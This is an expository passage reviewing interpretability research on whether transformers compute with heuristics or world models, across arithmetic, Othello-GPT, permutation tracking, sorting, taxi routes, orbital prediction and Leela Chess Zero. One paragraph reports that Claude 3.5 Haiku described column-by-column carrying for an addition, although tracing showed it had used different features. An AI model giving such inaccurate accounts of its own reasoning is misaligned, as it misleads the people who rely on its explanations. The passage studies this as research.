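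So some of the disagreement is about the level of description. But the clock account also claims that the model first builds a single representation of a + b and that later layers read the answer from it, which the bag-of-heuristics account doesn't require. The evidence for this claim is fairly good in GPT-J and weaker in Llama, where Nikankin and colleagues did most of their work. The two teams' results for GPT-J are also hard to compare, because GPT-J got most additions wrong when it was given numbers up to 300 and no instruction.

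The waves alone are not evidence for either account. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that different language models all develop waves in their number representations, but only some arrange the numbers so that a linear readout can separate them. Whether a model does this depends on the data, the architecture, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the training method. In models trained from scratch on addition with one token per number, the representations varied at random with the training method.

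### Tests that could separate them

Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity at the last position with a fitted helix for a + b, which also removed any separate information there about a and b. A stricter test would change only the helix for a + b. If the answer changed to match the new sum, later layers would be getting it from that helix. If much of the answer came from rules based directly on a and b, those rules would still push the output toward the old sum.

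Problems with more digits than any in training would test whether a model has learned a general procedure. The method taught in school repeats the same step for each column, so it works for numbers of any length. A rule for answers between 150 and 180 is of little use for a ten-digit sum. Consistent success on much longer numbers would therefore be strong evidence that the model isn't relying on a collection of rules tied to particular ranges. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have a procedure that works only for the token positions it has seen, or too few layers to pass a carry across many columns.

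A transformer can learn a reliable algorithm for addition. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained one to add multi-digit numbers and verified its whole algorithm, including rare edge cases. Because they trained it specifically to add, the result does not show what ordinary pretraining produces.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a partial version of column-by-column addition in language models, with largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. To test how carrying works, the researchers ran a model on 347 + 231, which needs no carry, and inserted the units neurons' activity from 347 + 415, which does. The results suggested that other parts of the model, not these neurons, handle the carry. Such a circuit would be more orderly than a set of unrelated rules, but the algorithm is incomplete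 without the carrying mechanism.

How a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for models that read each digit as a separate token, because human methods of arithmetic depend on separating the digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention one such model, Gemma 2, which therefore needs some way to combine the digits.

A general procedure should also work on problems in different formats. *Assign and Add* found that a small transformer trained on modular addition uses the same circuit to add numbers given directly and numbers assigned to variables. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the heuristic neurons of language models work the same way on problems written in symbols, words and code.

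### Writing out the steps

These language-model results all concern answers that a model gives without first writing out its steps. If it does write them out, each new token takes another forward pass, and the model can read its earlier results from the text. It can add one column, write down the carry and use it in the next column. With a calculator, it only has to write the right expression and copy the result. A model can therefore be very accurate on long sums even if it uses heuristics within each pass.

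A model's written explanation of how it found an answer is also unreliable. After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36 + 59 in one word, Anthropic researchers asked how it had done so. It described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. When the researchers traced the answer itself, they found the same features for rough size and last digit as before.

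## Heuristics and world models in networks trained on games, maps and permutations

Games, maps and puzzles allow a similar test on longer sequences, because researchers know the exact state behind each sequence, such as the position of every disc on a board. A network has a world model if it represents that state internally and uses it to make predictions. Such a network could still compute the state with heuristics, so researchers have to find out both whether it represents the state and how it computes it.

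### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board. On each turn, a player places a disc so that it and another of their discs trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between them. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can change squares in many parts of the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier moves. Each token stands for one of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. The researchers did not give the network the rules or any information about which squares are next to each other. After it trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A second version, trained on about 112,000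 championship games, made an illegal top prediction 5.17% of the time.

Memorised games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues chose one of Othello's four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. A network trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of 0.02% on sequences it had never seen.

The researchers looked for a representation of the board inside the network by training probes, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the network's activations. At the best layer, a probe with a hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7% of squares. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, was wrong on more than 20%, not much better than a linear probe applied to an untrained network.

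Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had failed because of its labels. The probe classified squares as black, white or empty, but the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy. No weighted sum can convert these labels into colours, because the conversion is an XOR problem. A disc is black if either it is White's turn or the disc is "mine", but not both.

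Li and colleagues edited the network's representation of the board to test whether the network uses it, which a probe's accuracy alone can't show. They changed the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both missing legal moves and illegal ones. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got an average of 0.10 errors by simply adding a fixed direction, such as "mine", to the activity at each layer.

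The network therefore has a world model in the sense used here. Gradients from later tokens help it track even squares that do not affect the next move. But it may not always need the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that simpler circuits may be enough in these positions, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Edits to the board still changed the predictions in late positions, so the network probably uses both the board and simpler circuits.

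### How the network fills in the board

In 2024, researchers tried to trace how Othello-GPT computes this board. Their best guess was that it uses a bag of heuristics. One rule, which they traced through the first two layers, shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if A4 has been played and B4 and C4 are not empty. The rule also fires when B4 or C4 is really "mine", and the record is then wrong for a few layers until other rules correct it.

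They found local rules for legal moves too. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs that make some move legal, and many neurons detect a handful of them for a single move. Such neurons in three of the layers detected 75% of the arrangements almost perfectly. Removing one of them from the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played, which helps because corner moves are rarely legal early in the game.

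The researchers described this as interim work and could not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm. They also said the network may be much too large for its task, since 25 million weights leave room for many separate rules.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. All of them learned the layout of the board, and they learned very similar features. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work. But the similarity is only mild evidence against a bag of heuristics, because different networks could compute the same board layout using different local rules.

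### What eight layers can do

Othello-GPT has to compute each board from the list of moves, mostly in parallel. It has too few layers to keep a record of the board and update it after every move, up to 60 times in a row, as an ordinary program would. If it completes the board for move 20 in layer 6, only later layers can use that board. Layer 7 could then update it for move 21, and layer 8, the last layer, could update it for move 22.

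A large set of local rules may be close to the best method under this constraint, and it may be more orderly than it looks. An ordinary program for finding legal moves checks each square in every direction, one at a time. If all those checks ran at the same time, they would look like a thousand unrelated pattern detectors, although they all follow from one sentence in the rules of the game. A transformer reuses its weights at every position in the sequence, but not for every square of the board, so it needs many detectors even for a function with a short description. This argument is weaker for rules such as the one about A4, which do not follow from the rules of Othello and are sometimes wrong.

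In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu, Ash and colleagues worked out how a shallow transformer can replace a long step-by-step process. An automaton has a finite number of states, and each input moves it from one state to another. A recurrent network can follow it one step at a time. Liu and colleagues call a circuit a "shortcut" if it gives the same answers with far fewer layers than there are steps.

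The most general shortcut combines the inputs with one another before applying them to a state. Suppose there are three cups in a row, one with a ball under it, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again, and finally 1 and 3. One layer can work out the joint effect of the first two swaps and that of the last two. The next layer combines these results:

| | A ball starting at 1 ends at | A ball starting at 2 ends at | A ball starting at 3 ends at |
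|---|---|---|---|
| First two swaps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Last two swaps | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| All four swaps | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ball always ends where it began, and the circuit computes this without computing the ball's position after each swap. Each extra layer doubles the number of swaps the circuit can combine, so 100 swaps take seven layers and a million take 20. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can do this for any automaton. However, the width of their circuit grows with the number of states, and Othello has far too many possible boards for that to be practical.

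A transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate some automata on sequences of any length. One layer can compute parity by using attention to add up the 1s and neurons to decide whether the total is odd. Two layers can track the position of someone walking back and forth in a corridor by finding the last time a wall stopped them. But tracking the order of five objects takes more layers as the sequence of rearrangements grows, unless a widely held conjecture about the limits of parallel computation is false.

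Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to follow 19 automata through random sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs reached over 99% accuracy. The networks saw at most a million sequences, far too few for memorisation to explain this accuracy. Training was unstable, but the results show that transformers can learn shortcuts.

These shortcuts worked less well on unusual inputs. The number of 1s falls outside the range from 30 to 70 in only about one in 30,000 random 100-bit sequences, so a network that counts the 1s and then looks up whether the total is odd is trained on almost no very high or low totals. As this explanation predicts, accuracy on parity dropped for sequences with uncommon totals and for sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network made no errors in either case.

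A complete shortcut is as exact as the step-by-step method. The transformers failed because they had learned one part of the shortcut, the link between totals and parity, only for common totals. Liu and colleagues also trained transformers to write down each state and to pay more attention to recent tokens. These transformers learned the step-by-step method and handled the unusual sequences too.

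### Two ways to track a permutation

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied how transformers track three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes to give the order of the objects after each one. Many other problems, such as evaluating logical formulas, can be translated into tracking five objects.

To identify the models' method, Li and colleagues trained probes on every layer and copied activity from one sequence into a run on another. With each layer, the sequences whose final order a probe could read roughly doubled in length, as you would expect if the models combined rearrangements in the way shown for the cups. The researchers found no sign that the models went through the rearrangements one at a time.

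Only some of the models did this for the whole order at once. The others first computed its parity (whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps), which depends only on how many of the rearrangements are odd. Some attention heads in their early layers focused on the odd rearrangements. The parity rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders of five objects, leaving the later layers to find the right one among the other 60.

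Models that started with parity generally did worse on long sequences. Their answers still had the right parity at lengths where they no longer gave the right order, so the failure was in the second stage, which has to determine everything about the order that parity leaves out. Li and colleagues suspect that this stage is brittle and may rely on heuristics or memorisation.

During training, the first kind of model improved at parity and the full order together, and tended to reach a lower loss sooner. The second kind learned parity for the entire length of the training sequences before it learned the full order. The parity heuristic remained part of the final circuit in these models, although they could have learned a better method without it.

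Small differences in training affected which method a model learned, and for some models the order of the training data alone changed the result. About half of the GPT-2 models learned each method. Pythia models tended to learn the direct method if they had been pretrained on text, and the parity method if they started from random weights. Li and colleagues could also steer models toward either method. Models trained first on parity learned the parity method, while models trained first on next-token prediction, with sequences in which certain rearrangements tended to occur together, always learned the direct method.

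They caution that a real model may match the pattern expected of an algorithm and still do something more complicated. They also leave open whether language models use either method to follow the events in a text.

### Two ways to sort a list

The circuit that does more computation can be the one that generalises better. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers, a task that needs only one layer. All the networks learned to sort such lists perfectly, but they fell into two groups. Removing the second attention layer made no difference in the single-stage networks, but reduced the share of correctly sorted lists to about zero in the two-stage networks.

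The two-stage networks sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, while the single-stage networks failed on them. Gatmiry and colleagues traced much of the difference to the gaps between neighbouring numbers. If you draw 16 numbers from the range 1 to 128, neighbours in the sorted list are 7.6 apart on average. With 64 numbers, they are about 2 apart, and with all 128, every gap is 1. The single-stage networks could not sort consecutive numbers even when the lists were no longer than those in training. Random lists of that length almost never consist of consecutive numbers, so this weakness did not show up in their test accuracy.

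In the two-stage networks, the first attention layer mostly handles small gaps and the second handles large ones. For medium-sized gaps, the first layer appears to give the second an upper limit on the next number, which leaves fewer candidates.

Gatmiry and colleagues could control whether a network became two-stage by changing the relative scale of its two layers' starting weights. When both layers' weights started at the same scale, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. When the second layer's weights started 30% larger, all of them did, and when the first layer's started 20% larger, none did.

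When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the single-stage networks did better on long lists than the networks that used both layers. The two-stage networks made more errors when many numbers were close to the smallest one, which happens more often in long lists. The number of layers a circuit uses is one possible measure of its simplicity, but it did not predict which circuit would generalise in these experiments. Generalisation depended on which inputs each circuit got wrong and whether those inputs became more common in longer lists.

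### A map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that common tests for world models are too easy. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each holding up to 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A predictor that gives every column a probability of one in seven contains no information about the board. Its moves are still legal in more than 99% of states, because a move is illegal only when its column is full.

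They therefore designed two tests that look further ahead than the next token:

- Compression: if two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: if two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow different continuations, and the differences should be the right ones.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The map in their data has 4,580 intersections. Each route lists a starting point and a destination, followed by directions such as "North" or "East". The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. They trained one network on the shortest routes, one on the shortest routes under varying traffic conditions, and one on random routes.

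All three looked excellent on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and a linear probe could recover the current intersection more than 90% of the time. For new pairs of starting points and destinations, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The new tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Compression | Share of true differences found | Share of differences found that were true |
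|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 5% | 24% | 37% |
| Random | 50% | 100% | 99% |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from the routes that the third network produced. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers to cross others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors cannot explain the strange streets.

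Finally, they forced the networks to take detours by replacing some of their turns with the legal turn that the network had ranked lowest. A route to the destination always remained. With no detours, 99% of the first network's routes were valid. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, 66% were valid, and with a 10% chance, only 6% were. The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 turns, so at 1% per turn, about a third of routes would include at least one detour. About a third of routes failed, which suggests that a single detour usually made a route invalid. The network trained on random routes did far better, still completing 51% of its routes when the chance of a detour was 75%.

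The tests also gave mixed results for Othello. The Othello-GPT trained on random games passed both tests and played almost perfectly after forced changes to its moves. The version trained on championship games did poorly on both tests and failed immediately after such changes. The random-game network's circuits look like a bag of heuristics, so local rules can add up to a coherent world model.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models logic puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution but scored only 21% on compression, where the other seven models scored between 8% and 53%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

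One objection is that the tests measure behavior that the training objective does not reward. Shortest routes contain no legal but pointless turns, so a network trained only on them is correct, given its data, to assign such turns almost no probability. Training also does not penalize errors in contexts that never occur in the data, such as the rest of a route after a detour. The networks that failed after detours may therefore have lacked the right data, not the ability to learn a map. The better results from networks trained on random routes and random games support this explanation.

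Similarly, a perfect predictor of championship Othello might fail the compression test. Even when two games reach the same board, the order of the moves could reveal something about how the players think and help predict their next move.

The scoring is also strict. The main tests count a continuation as allowed only if the model gives every token in it a probability above 1%, so almost identical predictions, such as 0.9% and 1.1%, can count as different. But none of these objections fully explains why the network trained on random routes passed only half of the compression tests, or why its map was so distorted.

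### Orbits without gravity

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that applies to many other problems.

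Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on a planet. These examples should have been enough if the network had learned Newton's laws, but the forces it produced were inaccurate, and the formulas that best described them looked nothing like Newton's. The formula also changed with the set of solar systems they used, so they concluded that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics.

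They based this on a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It trains a network on many small, made-up tasks whose answers depend only on the true state. It then checks whether the network gives matching answers for inputs that share a state and tends to give different answers for inputs that don't. Networks trained on Othello did poorly on this test too. They tended to treat boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, even when the discs were in different places. Networks that scored better on the probe were also better at learning other tasks based on the same state.

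This test measures how a network adapts to a new task, not how it makes its original predictions. The edits showed that Othello-GPT's representation of the board affects its moves, but a new task might still be easier to learn from the list of legal moves. In the simulated solar systems, the planets did not affect one another, so each followed an ellipse around its sun. A network could work out the ellipse from earlier positions and predict the next position without computing gravity, and the training loss would not favour computing gravity instead.

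Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to how the experiment presented the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens with unrelated starting embeddings, so it had to learn from the data which tokens were close together in space. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of its embeddings explained 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and points on a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to compute from such imprecise positions, although the embeddings might have encoded the positions more accurately in a form that a linear readout cannot find.

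In a simpler one-dimensional task, they measured how this map depends on the amount of data and the number of tokens:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Here R² is the share of variation the readout explains, V is the number of different position tokens and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Halving V reduces the unexplained share by about 60%, a slightly larger reduction than doubling D gives. Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, but small errors then build up as the network extends an orbit. Liu and colleagues reduced this buildup by adding noise to the earlier positions during training.

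With these changes, their transformers learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get something closer to Newton, the researchers also had to limit how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's current motion in a straight line, and the last adds the acceleration a(t) caused by gravity. A network given only the last few positions cannot fit a whole ellipse well, so computing this acceleration should improve its predictions. Liu and colleagues report that networks with a short context developed representations of the force, while those with a long context continued to fit ellipses.

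Their results show that transformers can learn a Newtonian solution when researchers replace the tokens with numbers and choose a context length that suits Newton's laws. This is consistent with the finding that ordinary next-token training, without those changes, failed to produce one. For an unknown process, nobody would know in advance which restrictions to impose.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

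Evidence from chess suggests that a network can learn more than heuristics about the current position. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program whose transformer suggests moves in a single forward pass. In 2024, researchers found that in some positions the network represents predicted later moves in the game. Disrupting its activity on the squares involved in those moves made it much worse at choosing the right current move. When one line of play was clearly best, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

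A limited number of layers therefore does not rule out some form of look-ahead. But Leela was trained on games against itself to imitate moves chosen by a search through possible continuations, not to predict the next token. This training directly rewarded it for anticipating what a search would find. Leela is also given the position of every piece, whereas Othello-GPT has to work out the board from a list of moves.
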